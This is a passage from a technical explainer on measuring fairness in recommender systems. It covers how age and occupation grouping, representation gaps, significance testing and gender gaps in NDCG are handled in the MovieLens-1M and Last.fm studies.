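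Every row describes the same recommendations to the same people. A tester who split the users at age 25 would report that age makes no difference, but one who split them at 56 would report that the oldest users get lists little more than half as good as everyone else's. The split at 25 misses the differences because each group mixes well-served and badly served users, and the two averages happen to match. None of the two-way splits shown reveals how badly the under-18s are served, because there are too few of them to lower the younger group's average much.

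Merging groups cannot widen the gap between the best and worst group averages, because the average of a merged group always lies between the averages of its parts. A study with two age groups will therefore tend to report a smaller gap than a study with seven, even if both test the same system. Published age gaps are comparable only when the studies use the same age groups.

The six boundaries between ML-1M's age brackets allow 63 ways to divide users into two or more groups of neighbouring brackets. Someone who tried them all and reported only the most convenient one could use the invented scores above to support almost any conclusion.

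### Three sets of bins for Last.fm listeners

Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson (2022), in *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness*, tested the effect of binning on records of 358,868 users of the music service Last.fm and their most-played artists. Four-fifths of the users had given their age in years, so the researchers could set the boundaries between age groups anywhere.

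*All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?* (2018), by Michael Ekstrand and colleagues, found significant differences between age groups on Last.fm but not on ML-1M. Neophytou and colleagues repeated the test with a different recommender, alternating least squares, a form of matrix factorisation for implicit feedback. They used 50 numbers to represent each user and each artist.

They first removed users with 40 or fewer recorded artists, roughly 10% of the total. In each of five rounds, they picked 5,000 test users at random and hid a fifth of each user's artists. They trained the recommender on the remaining data, produced 1,000 recommendations per test user and scored these by NDCG. For ML-1M, they divided all 6,040 users into five sets of 1,208, so that each user was a test user once.

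They then sorted the Last.fm users by age in three ways:

| Bins | How they were drawn | Were the differences significant? | Was there a steady decline with age? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original brackets | uneven, as in the 2018 study | yes | no |
| Equal width | 15 years each | yes | no |
| Equal numbers | 1–18, 19–20, 21–22, 23–24, 25–27, 28–33, 34 or over | yes | yes |

The Kruskal–Wallis significance test ranks all users by score and checks whether some groups rank higher on average than chance would explain. It ignores the order of the groups, so a significant result can mean a steady decline, a peak in the middle or a single odd group, and the tester has to look at the group averages to see which. Recommendation quality varied with age in all three sets of bins, but it fell steadily as users got older only in the set with equal numbers of users per bin.

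The reason is probably that most of the Last.fm users were young. Five of the seven equal-sized groups cover users aged 27 or younger. With 15-year bins, most of these users fall into the same bin, which hides any decline among them, and the older bins contain few users.

Equal-sized groups have a drawback here too, because everyone aged 34 or over is in one group. The steady decline is therefore mainly a finding about people between their teens and early thirties, and it does not show whether listeners of 60 fare worse than listeners of 40. The youngest group starts at age 1, which suggests that some users gave false ages.

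On ML-1M, Neophytou and colleagues had to use the existing age brackets, and they again found a downward trend with age. The differences between brackets were significant for NDCG and one of two other measures, but not for mean reciprocal rank, which considers only how high the first wanted film appears. The paper plots the average scores but does not give the numbers, so it is better evidence for the direction of the trend than for its size.

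Older users may get worse recommendations partly because the recommender has less data about them, and age itself may not be the cause. Neophytou and colleagues sorted Last.fm users into seven levels by how much they listened, and 24% of those aged 34 or over were at the lowest level, compared with 8% of those aged 19–20. They also trained a model to predict each user's NDCG from several features. The best predictor was how much the user listened (or, on ML-1M, rated), followed by how popular the user's favourites were, and then some of the age features. Neophytou and colleagues warn that poor recommendations could also lead people to use a service less.

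### Occupation: 21 codes

Occupations have no natural order, so a tester can't simply merge neighbours. The codes in ML-1M also differ far more in size than the age brackets do:

| Occupation | Users | Share | Group in *Stairway to Fairness* |
|---|---|---|---|
| College or graduate student | 759 | 12.6% | non-working |
| Other or not specified | 711 | 11.8% | left out |
| Executive or managerial | 679 | 11.2% | working |
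| Academic or educator | 528 | 8.7% | working |
| Technician or engineer | 502 | 8.3% | working |
| Programmer | 388 | 6.4% | working |
| Sales or marketing | 302 | 5.0% | working |
| Writer | 281 | 4.7% | working |
| Artist | 267 | 4.4% | working |
| Self-employed | 241 | 4.0% | probably working |
| Doctor or health care | 236 | 3.9% | working |
| K–12 (school) student | 195 | 3.2% | non-working |
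| Clerical or administrative | 173 | 2.9% | working |
| Scientist | 144 | 2.4% | working |
| Retired | 142 | 2.4% | non-working |
| Lawyer | 129 | 2.1% | working |
| Customer service | 112 | 1.9% | working |
| Homemaker | 92 | 1.5% | non-working |
| Unemployed | 72 | 1.2% | non-working |
| Tradesman or craftsman | 70 | 1.2% | working |
| Farmer | 17 | 0.3% | working |

The counts add up to 6,040, and anyone can check them against the occupation column of the users file. There are 45 college students for every farmer.

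Keeping all 21 occupation codes preserves the most information, and *From Social to Individuals* does so when it models how film preferences vary by occupation. In a fairness test, however, the gap between the best-served and worst-served of 21 groups will look large even if the recommender serves every occupation equally well.

Dividing users into more groups tends to produce larger gaps by chance. For one recommender that Rampisela and colleagues tested on ML-1M, individual users' NDCG scores had a standard deviation of 0.33. A rough calculation from that figure suggests that randomly dividing 6,040 equally served users into two halves would typically produce a gap of about 0.007 between their averages. Randomly dividing them into 21 equal groups would typically produce a gap of about 0.07 between the highest and lowest averages. The gap would typically be even larger with groups the size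 of the real occupations, because the average of a small group, such as the 17 farmers, can vary widely by chance.

Merging the rare occupation codes reduces this noise, but the occupations have little in common. Eight codes have fewer than 150 users: scientist, retired, lawyer, customer service, homemaker, unemployed, tradesman and farmer. Together they would form a group of 778 people, which is big enough for a reliable average, but a low score for the group would not show which of its members were getting poor recommendations.

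Merging occupations that resemble each other in some relevant way makes more sense. Scientists could join academics (672 people), customer service could join clerical work (285), and lawyers could join doctors (365). This takes judgement, and another tester might put scientists with engineers instead. Even after merging, the dataset has too few people in some occupations, such as farmers and tradesmen, who together number only 87.

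### Working and non-working users

Rampisela and colleagues went further and reduced occupation to two groups. They counted students, homemakers, retired people and unemployed people as non-working, and everyone else with a stated occupation as working. They left out users with an unspecified occupation and users under 18.

Leaving out code 0 ("other" or not specified) also removes people who said they had a job that wasn't listed. The code covers 711 users, more than any working occupation. Dividing the whole dataset this way, including under-18s, gives 4,069 working users, 1,260 non-working users and 711 in neither group.

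The published count of working occupations does not match the codes. Removing code 0 and the five non-working codes (two are for students) from the 21 codes leaves 15, but Rampisela and colleagues refer to "14 occupations ranging from farmer to executive". Neither their paper nor Rampisela's thesis lists the 14. They may have miscounted, one rare occupation may have had no users left in the test data, or they may have excluded "self-employed" because it describes how someone is employed more than what they do. The last explanation is plausible because they cite the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational employment estimates, which exclude the self-employed. That exclusion would affect up to 241 users, while a miscount would affect none. Running the researchers' public code would settle the question.

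The makeup of the non-working group matters more than whether 14 or 15 is correct. Students make up 954 of the 1,260 non-working users, or 76%. Without the 195 school students, most of whom are presumably under 18, the share is still 71%. A comparison of working and non-working users on ML-1M is therefore largely a comparison of workers and students. Retired people make up only 11% of the non-working group, so a recommender could serve them badly without much effect on the group's average.

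Rampisela and colleagues class students as non-working, although many students also have jobs. They cite a Eurostat page on young people in the labour market for this decision, and the section they link to is headed "Half worked while studying".

The average for working users hides poor recommendations for farmers even more completely. Suppose the average NDCG for working users were 0.14 and all 17 farmers got useless lists that scored 0. Raising the farmers' scores to 0.14 would raise the working average by less than 0.001. The two-way split also puts cleaners, if any are among the users, in the same group as lawyers, so it cannot be used to detect a gap related to income or class.

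Occupation overlaps with age as well. In Rampisela's thesis, a table of the 620 ML-1M test users gives these figures:

| Age | Test users | Non-working | Share non-working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 110 | 65 | 59% |
| 25–49 | 437 | 67 | 15% |
| 50 or over | 73 | 10 | 14% |

Nearly half of the non-working test users are under 25, compared with 9% of the working ones. An age gap in recommendation quality can therefore show up as an occupation gap. Suppose quality depended only on age, with an invented NDCG of 0.16 for users aged 18–24, 0.14 for 25–49 and 0.10 for 50 or over. Non-working users would then average 0.146 and working users 0.137.

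The remedy is to compare working and non-working people of the same age. That is feasible for the two younger groups, but the group aged 50 or over has only ten non-working people on whom to judge the recommender. Adding gender divides the test users into 12 intersectional groups, whose members share several attributes at once. The largest has 279 users, and the smallest, women aged 50 or over who are not in paid work, has two.

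### Choosing groups before the test

Most of these problems are manageable if the tester makes the decisions in the right order.

1. Keep the finest data available. A company that asks for a year of birth can form any age groups later, while one that asks for a bracket is stuck with it. Where privacy rules out storing exact ages, narrow brackets of equal width leave more options than ML-1M's. The tester should also keep the original occupation codes next to any merged version, so that others can regroup them.

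2. Write down the groups, and the reason for them, before calculating any scores by group. For a film service, the reason might be that students and retired people have different amounts of free time. Looking at how many users each group has is fine at this stage, since that gives no hint of which grouping will produce a small gap.

3. Set a minimum group size. If users' scores have a standard deviation of *s*, and the tester wants each group's average to be accurate to within a margin *m* about 95% of the time, the group needs roughly

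$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\,s}{m}\right)^2$$

users. With the standard deviation of 0.33 and a margin of 0.05, that comes to about 170. All seven age brackets in ML-1M would pass, and so would 13 of the 21 occupation codes. What counts, though, is the number of users in the test data. Rampisela and colleagues split the ratings by date, which left them with only 73 test users of 50 or over. A tester should list groups below the minimum as too small to judge, because leaving them out of the results could give the impression that they had passed.

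4. Report several groupings, with one chosen in advance as the main result. On ML-1M, the seven original brackets are a good choice for the main result, since readers can merge them as they like if the tester gives the number of users and the average score for each. Splits at 35 and 45 would show how far the gap depends on the boundary. If a gap appears at 45 and not at 35, the tester should report both results and look at the brackets in between before drawing any conclusion about older users.

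## Measuring which users the data leaves out

A group in ML-1M may be too small to judge because few such people exist, or because most of them are missing from the dataset. To tell which, a tester compares the group's share of the data with its share of a reference population, such as US residents in 2000. The difference between the two shares is the representation gap.

### The gap as a difference and as a ratio

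If a group makes up a share *d* of the dataset and a share *r* of the reference population, there are two ways to express the gap:

$$\text{difference}=d-r\qquad\qquad\text{ratio}=\frac{d}{r}$$

ML-1M has 1,709 women and 4,331 men, according to *python大作业*, a student's course project that tallies the public files, so women are 28.3% of users. They were 50.9% of the US population in the 2000 census, according to the Administration on Aging's *Comparison of the Age Distribution of the US Resident Population*. Their share of ML-1M is 22.6 percentage points lower, which means the dataset has about 56% as many women as a random sample of Americans of the same size would. The gap is too large to be due to chance, since a random sample of 6,040 people would usually come within about 1.3 points of the true share.

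The table shows the same calculation for one age group and one occupation, with two references for each. The age figures come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *United States Population, year 2000* and the Iowa Data Center's *Population by Selected Age Groups for the U.S. and all States*. For school students, the reference is everyone of school age.

| Group in ML-1M | Share | Reference | Share of reference | Difference (points) | Ratio |
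|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 28.3% | US population, 2000 | 50.9% | −22.6 | 0.56 |
| Women | 28.3% | MovieLens users of 1997–98 (ML-100K) | 28.8% | −0.5 | 0.98 |
| Aged 50 or over | 14.5% | US population, 2000 | 27.6% | −13.1 | 0.53 |
| Aged 50 or over, among adults | 15.1% | US adults, 2000 | about 36% | about −21 | 0.41 |
| School students | 3.2% | ages 5–17 in the US population | 18.9% | −15.6 | 0.17 |
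| School students | 3.2% | ages 14–17 among Americans of 14 or over | 7.1% | −3.9 | 0.45 |

Internet users would be a fairer reference for women than the whole population, because people could only join MovieLens online. Women were roughly half of American internet users by 2000. If they were exactly half, the difference would be −21.7 points and the ratio 0.57, almost the same as with the census. Even if they were only 45%, the ratio would be 0.63, so lack of internet access explains little of the shortage of women. There is no shortage compared with earlier MovieLens users, but only because the site had been attracting mostly men for years.

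The reference matters more for age. Children were a quarter of the US population but hardly any of them used MovieLens, and their absence raises every adult group's share of the dataset. Taking children out of both sides widens the gap for people aged 50 or over from 13 points to about 21. For school students a narrower reference has the opposite effect. Few five-year-olds would rate films on a website, and counting only people of 14 or over raises the ratio from 0.17 to 0.45. (This assumes that all ML-1M users were at least 14, which the "under 18" bracket can't confirm.)

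The difference and the ratio can also rank groups differently. Compared with the whole population, women have a larger difference than school students, but students are much more underrepresented when measured by the ratio. An underrepresented group's difference can't exceed its share of the reference population, so a group that makes up 2% of the population could be missing entirely and still show a gap of only two percentage points. The ratio avoids this problem but is unstable when a group has few users. It makes sense to report both measures and always state the reference population.

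### Fewer women, and fewer ratings from each

Women wrote 246,440 of the 1,000,209 ratings in ML-1M, or 24.6%. Their share of ratings is lower than their share of users because the average woman rated 144 films and the average man 174. The overall average is 165.6, so

$$28.3\%\times\frac{144.2}{165.6}=24.6\%$$

A group's share of users matters most when measuring recommendation quality, because an average over fewer people is less reliable. Its share of ratings matters more for training. Ordinary matrix factorisation weights every rating equally, so a user with 400 ratings has 20 times the influence of a user with 20.

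A group's share of the ratings can be smaller or larger than its share of users. The 142 retired users made up 2.4% of users but supplied only 1.4% of the ratings, because they rated an average of 97 films each. The 72 unemployed users rated an average of 207 each, so their share of the ratings was larger than their share of users.

A single figure for women also hides large differences between types of film. These are women's shares of the ratings in some of the 18 genres, calculated from the counts in *python大作业* (a film with several genres counts in each):

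| Genre | Ratings by women | Women's share |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | 50,297 | 34.1% |
| Musical | 13,505 | 32.5% |
| Children's | 21,317 | 29.5% |
| Drama | 98,153 | 27.7% |
| Action | 45,650 | 17.7% |
| Sci-Fi | 27,400 | 17.4% |
| Western | 3,477 | 16.8% |

Even for romances, men gave about two-thirds of the ratings. For Westerns, the model has about two ratings per woman, too few to learn much about which Westerns women like.

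### Gender, age and occupation together

Combining two genders, seven age brackets and 21 occupation codes gives 294 possible groups, with an average of about 20 users each. Some groups, such as retired under-18s, should be empty. The 17 farmers could fall into as many as 14 groups, and only about five would be women if farmers had the same share of women as other users.

Rampisela and colleagues sorted their 620 test users into 12 far coarser groups, but even these are mostly very small. The table below combines their smallest and largest group sizes with the breakdown by age and work in Rampisela's thesis. The largest group, with 279 people, must belong to the row of 370 and is almost certainly the men in that row. The figures marked "about" are estimates that assume women are 28.3% of the row.

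| Age and work | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24, working | about 13 | about 32 | 45 |
| 18–24, non-working | about 18 | about 47 | 65 |
| 25–49, working | 91 | 279 | 370 |
| 25–49, non-working | about 19 | about 48 | 67 |
| 50 or over, working | about 18 | about 45 | 63 |
| 50 or over, non-working | 2 | 8 | 10 |

The published median is 31 users per group, slightly higher than the median of these estimates, so some of them must be a little off. Still, only one of the 12 groups has at least the 170 or so users needed for a margin of 0.05 in NDCG, and that group contains nearly half of all test users.

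Large datasets can still contain very small groups of users. Rampisela and colleagues used a Last.fm dataset with 16,611 test users, and the smallest of its 29 groups had one person. Their dataset of job applications had 36 groups, defined by degree, experience and field of study, with a median of seven people per group.

### Where people drop out

A person had to pass several stages to end up in a fairness test on ML-1M, and each stage may have removed more people from some groups than from others.

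The first stage was joining the site and staying long enough to benefit from it. For years, MovieLens required new users to rate 15 films before it gave them personal recommendations, according to GroupLens's *Recommending for new users is surprisingly difficult*. This would have discouraged people who had seen few films or had little time. GroupLens's public data exclude visitors who gave up, so outsiders can't measure which users were lost at this stage.

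Next, users had to volunteer some personal details. An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 35% of eligible users were women, and that 60% of the women and 80% of the men gave their details. Women's share of the dataset would then be

$$\frac{0.35\times0.60}{0.35\times0.60+0.65\times0.80}=28.8\%$$

which is close to the actual figure in ML-1M. A gap of this kind reflects who trusts a website with personal information, and recruiting more women would not remove it.

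Last.fm 360K, the music dataset that Neophytou and colleagues used, includes users who left fields blank. Of its users, 67% gave their gender as male, 24% as female, and 9% gave none. Women make up 26.4% of those who answered, a slightly smaller share than in ML-1M. Their share of all users would be 24% if none of the users who gave no gender were women and 33% if all of them were, so the dataset has far more men in either case.

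Of the users who left the gender field blank, 20% were at the lowest of Neophytou and colleagues' seven listening levels, compared with 16% of women and 13% of men. Dropping them makes the site's users look more active than they were, and ML-1M may be missing similar people.

The third stage is the minimum of 20 ratings per user. *Data Pruning in Recommender Systems Research* measured its effect on a random sample of 70,807 users from a 2018 MovieLens release that has no minimum. The rule would have removed 42% of the users but only 5% of the ratings. Six standard algorithms predicted the removed users' ratings less accurately, with a typical error of 1.03 stars, compared with 0.84 for everyone else. Tests on ML-1M therefore leave out many of the users whose ratings are hardest to predict.

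The 2018 release doesn't record gender, so it can't show whether the rule removes more women than men. The rule probably does, because the women who remain in ML-1M rated fewer films than the men. The percentages may also have been different in 2000.

Finally, researchers filter the data again. These are four versions of ML-1M from published fairness studies:

| Study | Main filters | Users left |
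|---|---|---|
| *Intersectional Two-sided Fairness in Recommendation* | films in six genres | 5,977 |
| Ungruh and colleagues | ratings of 4 or 5; at least 10 per user and per film | 5,949 |
| *A Fairness-aware Hybrid Recommender System* | films in five genres; users with more than 50 ratings | 2,965 |
| Rampisela and colleagues | adults with a stated occupation; ratings split by date | 620 (test users) |

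The filter in *Intersectional Two-sided Fairness in Recommendation* (2024) removes 1% of users but 60% of the ratings. *A Fairness-aware Hybrid Recommender System* (2018) removes half of the users and picks genres in which men and women differ strongly, to give the recommender more opportunity to be unfair. Selecting data this way is reasonable for testing a remedy, but a gap measured on such data is a poor guide to the size of the gap on the whole site.

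The split by date probably explains more of the drop to 620 than the missing occupations do. Rampisela and colleagues trained on earlier ratings and tested on later ones, which excludes anyone who rated films in one burst and never returned. This split imitates real use better than hiding ratings at random does, but it limits the test to the roughly one in ten users who kept coming back.

The share of women in each of these four versions may differ from 28.3%. Anyone who filters ML-1M should recalculate each group's share afterwards, and again for the test users.

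### Children in film, book and music data

Children are the clearest example of a group that is almost absent. Ungruh, Bellogín and colleagues (2025), in *Impacts of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children Across Domains*, compared them with adults in three datasets:

| Dataset | Users | Children's share of users | Children's share of ratings or plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-1M (films) | 6,040 | 3.7% | 2.7% |
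| Book-Crossing (books) | 35,029 | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| MLHD (music, from Last.fm) | 44,349 | 8.2% | 10.8% |

The paper gives children's share of ratings in ML-1M as 2.83%, but its average of 122.6 ratings per child works out at 2.7%. "Children" means under 18 for films and books but under 17 for music, because Last.fm had too many 17-year-olds for the researchers to treat them as a minority.

Under-18s gave only 6% of the ratings for children's films in ML-1M, so a recommender learns about these films almost entirely from adults, including parents and people remembering films from their own childhood. Under-18s rated documentaries only 130 times.

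This matters because children's tastes differ from adults'. Ungruh and colleagues found that in ML-1M, the share of viewing that went to each genre differed significantly between children and adults aged 18–49, except for adventure, horror and science fiction. Tastes also differed among children. In the book data, the genres 16-year-olds chose were closer to those of adults than to those of 12-year-olds. ML-1M puts all children in one age bracket, so nobody can use it to check whether the same is true of films.

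The researchers then trained recommenders on the children's data alone, to see whether adults' ratings were making children's recommendations worse. For films, this left 218 children. A popularity model improved, with NDCG rising from 0.129 to 0.152, because it now recommended the films most popular with children. The two personalised recommenders got worse, one falling from 0.292 to 0.197 and the other from 0.287 to 0.222, because there were too few children to learn individual tastes from. For these two, including adults' ratings helped more than it hurt.

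Small minorities don't always get worse recommendations. On ML-1M, the better personalised model served children worse than adults aged 18–49 (0.292 against 0.322), but on the music data it served them better (0.038 against 0.030). *Online Music Listening Culture of Kids and Adolescents* (2019) also found more accurate predictions for listeners aged 6 to 18 than for adults in another Last.fm dataset. Ungruh and colleagues suggest that this is because children on Last.fm like popular music, which recommenders tend to favour, while in the film and book data they prefer less popular items. A representation gap means there is little evidence about a group, but whether the group is badly served has to be measured separately.

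Some researchers remove minors from their datasets. Rampisela and colleagues did so to avoid processing children's data, which is a respectable reason, but it means their test can't detect poor service to children.

### Equal numbers, different behaviour

Including equal numbers of women and men would not make the data neutral. If someone kept all 1,709 women in ML-1M and picked 1,709 men at random, women would still supply only about 45% of the ratings, because the average man rated more films. They would supply about 57% of the ratings for romances and 35% of those for science fiction.

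Filtering can strengthen these contrasts. In the version of ML-1M used by *A Fairness-aware Hybrid Recommender System*, women rated an average of 55 romance films and 31 science fiction films, while men rated 37 and 50. Sampling equal numbers of women and men from these users would leave all four averages about the same.

The ratings aren't enough to tell why the averages differ. Women may like romances more, or friends, advertising and the site may have steered them towards romances. A model trained on the evened-out data would learn the pattern either way. Likewise, having equal numbers of men and women in a set of job applications wouldn't change a pattern of women applying mostly for lower-paid jobs.

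Even a dataset that matched the census exactly would include few members of small groups. A group that makes up 1% of the population would have about 60 people in a perfectly representative ML-1M, too few for a reliable average. A tester who wants to evaluate results for such a group needs to recruit more of its members than a proportional sample would include.

### Film raters of 2000 and users today

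The age labels in ML-1M date from 2000, so users recorded as 18–24 are now about 44 to 50. Today's 18-year-olds were not yet born, and the newest films in the dataset are from 2000. The US population has also aged, and by 2020 about 36% of Americans were 50 or over, judging by the census figures in SEWRPC's *Profile of General Population and Housing Characteristics*. Measured against the 2020 population, the ratio for this age group in ML-1M falls from 0.53 to 0.40.

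The share of women hardly changed between ML-100K and ML-1M, but later releases don't record gender, so we can't tell from the public data whether MovieLens still attracts mostly men. These data also provide little evidence about commercial film services, where many people never rate anything and the system learns from what they watch.

Findings about training methods should carry over to other data better than findings about particular groups of users. If a method shrinks a gap on ML-1M, that is a reason to try it elsewhere, since it can be applied to any table of ratings. Claims about what older women like to watch, or how much worse their recommendations are, depend on the people in the data. For such claims, 25-year-old ratings from volunteers on a university website are weak evidence, and a company should use its own data. It can start by comparing, for each group, the people who signed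 up with those still active a few months later, which no MovieLens release allows.

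## Testing whether groups get equally good recommendations

The standard test of equal quality is the quality gap. For women and men, with NDCG as the score, it is

$$\text{gap}=\frac{1}{n_M}\sum_{u\in M}\text{NDCG}(u)-\frac{1}{n_W}\sum_{u\in W}\text{NDCG}(u)$$

where *M* is the set of men in the test, *W* is the set of women, and *n* is the number of people in each. A positive gap means that men get better recommendations. The subtraction is easy, but the way a tester hides ratings and tunes the model can create or conceal a gap, and a small gap may be chance.

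### From ratings to a quality gap

1. Split the data. Melchiorre, Rekabsaz and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating gender fairness of recommendation algorithms in the music domain*, did this by person. They trained each model on 60% of the users, tuned it on another 20% and tested it on the last 20%, who were new to the model. For each test user, the model received a random 80% of the tracks that person had played and had to find the other 20%. The researchers rotated the sets five times, so that everyone was a test user once.

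2. Tune the model. Recommenders have settings, such as how many numbers represent each user, and researchers usually keep the settings with the best average score on the tuning users. Melchiorre and colleagues did this too. But 78% of their users were men, so settings that suit men had an advantage. A tester can avoid this by averaging the women's and men's scores separately and giving the two averages equal weight.

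3. Score each user separately. Pooling all the hidden ratings would give the heaviest users most of the weight.

4. Average the scores within each group, and note how many test users each average represents.

5. Subtract one average from the other, and check whether chance could explain the difference.

### Ruling out chance

Suppose the average recommendation quality score is 0.02 higher for men than for women. In a permutation test, the tester shuffles the gender labels among the users, computes the gap again, and repeats this thousands of times. If 30% of the shuffles produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, the observed gap is weak evidence of unequal service. If fewer than 5% do, researchers usually call the gap statistically significant.

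Melchiorre and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney test, the two-group counterpart of the Kruskal–Wallis test. The Mann–Whitney test uses only the order of users' scores, so a few extreme scores cannot distort it. But it does not directly test the difference in averages, so it can disagree with a permutation test. The researchers ran it on each of their five test sets, combined the results, and set a stricter significance threshold of 1%.

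The number of test users strongly affects how small a gap a test can detect. For the recommender on ML-1M whose user scores had a standard deviation of 0.33, a test on all 1,709 women and 4,331 men would measure the gap to within about 0.018. Rampisela and colleagues had 163 women and 457 men in their test set, which gives a margin of about 0.059. A test of that size would probably miss a real gap of 0.03, so reporting "no significant difference" without the margin would be misleading.

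In very large tests, a difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter. Melchiorre and colleagues also measured how varied the artists in each list were, on a scale from 0 to 1. One model scored 0.983 for men and 0.985 for women, a significant difference that no listener would notice.

Comparing many groups also produces false alarms. The seven age brackets in ML-1M form 21 pairs, and even if the recommender served every bracket equally well, about one pair would show a significant difference at the 5% level by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it here to about 0.24%. Neophytou and colleagues applied it in their tests of age and gender. The correction makes false alarms rare, but it also makes the tests miss more real gaps.

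### Gender gaps in music and film

Melchiorre and colleagues tested six recommenders on Last.fm listening records from 15,557 men and 4,415 women. The catalogue was a random sample of about 100,000 tracks, and each recommendation list had ten tracks.

| Recommender | How it chooses tracks | NDCG, men | NDCG, women | Gap | Women's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POP | most popular tracks for everybody | 0.045 | 0.049 | −0.004 | none |
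| BPR | matrix factorisation trained to rank played tracks above others | 0.129 | 0.117 | 0.012 | 9% |
| MultiVAE | neural network that compresses and rebuilds a user's history | 0.197 | 0.173 | 0.024 | 12% |
| ALS | matrix factorisation by alternating least squares | 0.251 | 0.205 | 0.046 | 18% |
| ItemKNN | tracks whose listeners overlap with those of the user's tracks | 0.313 | 0.259 | 0.054 | 17% |
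| SLIM | learned weights between pairs of tracks | 0.378 | 0.315 | 0.063 | 17% |

All five personalised recommenders gave significantly better recommendations to men than to women. The popularity model did slightly better for women, but the difference was not significant. More accurate recommenders had larger gaps. Melchiorre and colleagues find this particularly concerning because a company would probably choose SLIM, the most accurate one.

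The pattern is less alarming in the last column, calculated from their scores, which shows the women's shortfall as a share of the men's score. It levels off at 17% or 18% for the three best models. Women also got better recommendations from SLIM than men got from ItemKNN, and far better ones than either group got from BPR. The gap is a reason to improve SLIM for women, but a poor reason to replace it with BPR. Although BPR has a smaller gap, switching to it would cut women's average score from 0.315 to 0.117 and lower men's score too.

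*The demographics of cool*, an earlier comparison of recommenders in two domains, found that several methods were more accurate overall because they gave better results to dominant groups, while other users did not benefit. In the Last.fm data, women did benefit from the more accurate models, but less than men.

Melchiorre and colleagues also report a large gap in coverage, the share of all tracks that appear in at least one person's list. With ItemKNN, the men's lists covered 13.5% of tracks and the women's 5.1%. But there were three and a half times as many men as women, and a larger group's lists will together contain more different tracks even if each list is equally varied. A fair comparison would use equal numbers of women and men.

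Neophytou and colleagues report that *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?*, the study behind much of this work, found significant gender differences in both film and music data. In their own tests, women got worse recommendations than men, and people from countries with more users in the data got better recommendations than people from countries with fewer.

*All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?* found that larger groups got better recommendations only some of the time. Having more examples to learn from for those groups may therefore not fully explain the gaps in quality.

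### Ratings predicted too high or too low

NDCG measures the finished list. Yao and Huang (2017), in *New Fairness Metrics for Recommendation that Embrace Differences*, measure errors in the predicted ratings instead, film by film. Let $e_W(j)$ be the average predicted rating of film *j* among women minus their average actual rating, and let $e_M(j)$ be the same for men. Write $[x]_+$ for *x* if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Over *n* films, the four measures are

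$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{value unfairness}&=\frac1n\sum_j\bigl|e_W(j)-e_M(j)\bigr|\\
\text{absolute unfairness}&=\frac1n\sum_j\Bigl||e_W(j)|-|e_M(j)|\Bigr|\\
\text{underestimation unfairness}&=\frac1n\sum_j\Bigl|[-e_W(j)]_+-[-e_M(j)]_+\Bigr|\\
\text{overestimation unfairness}&=\frac1n\sum_j\Bigl|[e_W(j)]_+-[e_M(j)]_+\Bigr|
\end{aligned}
$$

An invented case with two films shows how they differ:

| Film | Women, actual and predicted | Men, actual and predicted | Value | Absolute | Under | Over |
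|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Emma* | 4.5, 4.0 | 3.0, 3.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *Heat* | 3.0, 3.0 | 4.0, 4.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Average | | | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

For *Emma*, the predictions are half a star too low for women and half a star too high for men, so the film will appear too low in women's lists and too high in men's. Value unfairness measures this difference, but absolute unfairness is zero because the errors are equally large.

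Which measure matters most depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Yao and Huang recommend measuring underestimation unfairness where missing a good recommendation is worse than getting an extra bad one, as it probably is with job adverts. Their own example is a university course recommender that underestimates women's interest in science because few women have taken science courses.

They tested this idea on simulated data from 400 students and 300 courses, in which they set each student's true preferences. In one version, the four types of student were equally common and equally likely to rate any course. In others, they skewed the numbers of each type, the courses that each type rated, or both. All four measures of unfairness were lowest in the balanced version and highest when both were skewed. Unfairness can therefore arise from who rates what, even if every rating is honest.

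For a test on real data, Yao and Huang selected 2,953 ML-1M users who had rated at least 50 films in five genres. Ordinary matrix factorisation had a value unfairness of 0.234 stars, an absolute unfairness of 0.126, an underestimation unfairness of 0.107 and an overestimation unfairness of 0.153. By the definitions above, the last two should add up to the value unfairness, as they do in the invented case. They add up to 0.260, so the calculation must have differed from the printed formulas in some way.

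These scores are also hard to interpret. None of the four measures shows which group is worse off, because each takes the absolute difference for every film. For the same reason, chance errors add up across films instead of canceling out. If predictions are typically wrong by 0.9 stars, the average error over ten women's ratings of a film will vary by almost 0.3 stars by chance alone. Even a perfectly fair model would therefore score well above zero on films with few ratings. A tester can find out how far above by shuffling the gender labels and recomputing the measures.

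### What might explain the gaps

In Neophytou and colleagues' tests, usage and a taste for popular items predicted recommendation quality better than age did. A gap in quality between women and men may therefore come from differences in how heavily they use the system.

Suppose light users have an average NDCG of 0.10 and heavy users 0.16, whatever their gender. If 60% of women and 30% of men are light users, women will average 0.124 and men 0.142. This gives an overall gap of 0.018, even though women and men who use the service equally have the same average.

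In the Last.fm data of Melchiorre and colleagues, the average man had played 153 tracks and the average woman 101. More data should help the recommender learn a person's taste, but it also makes the test easier. Hiding a fifth of the tracks leaves about 31 to find for the average man and 20 for the average woman. If each hidden track has a 5% chance of appearing in the top ten, the man will get about 1.5 hits and the woman one. The maximum is ten hits for both, so the man's score is higher even though the recommender is equally good at finding both users' tracks. Part of the published gap may come from this effect. Hiding the same number of tracks for everyone would remove the effect.

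A tester can also predict each user's NDCG from the number of ratings and compare how far women's and men's actual scores fall above or below the prediction. On ML-1M, men still do better after this adjustment and differences between age groups remain, so the amount of data does not seem to fully explain these gaps.

Popularity is a weaker explanation for the gender gap in music. Offline tests favour people with popular tastes, because the hidden items are mostly popular ones, which recommenders find most easily. But the women on Last.fm listened to tracks that were slightly more popular than the men's, which should have helped them. It probably did with the popularity model, the only one that served women better. On ML-1M, Boratto and colleagues' popularity model had one of the largest gaps in men's favour, so women's less typical taste in films may well have contributed to the gap there.

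The gap that remains after adjusting for activity and popularity might reflect tastes that few other users share, or films with too few ratings to learn from, rather than gender itself. Adjusting for those as well might shrink the gap further. That would help explain why women get worse recommendations, but it would not show that the recommendations they get are good.

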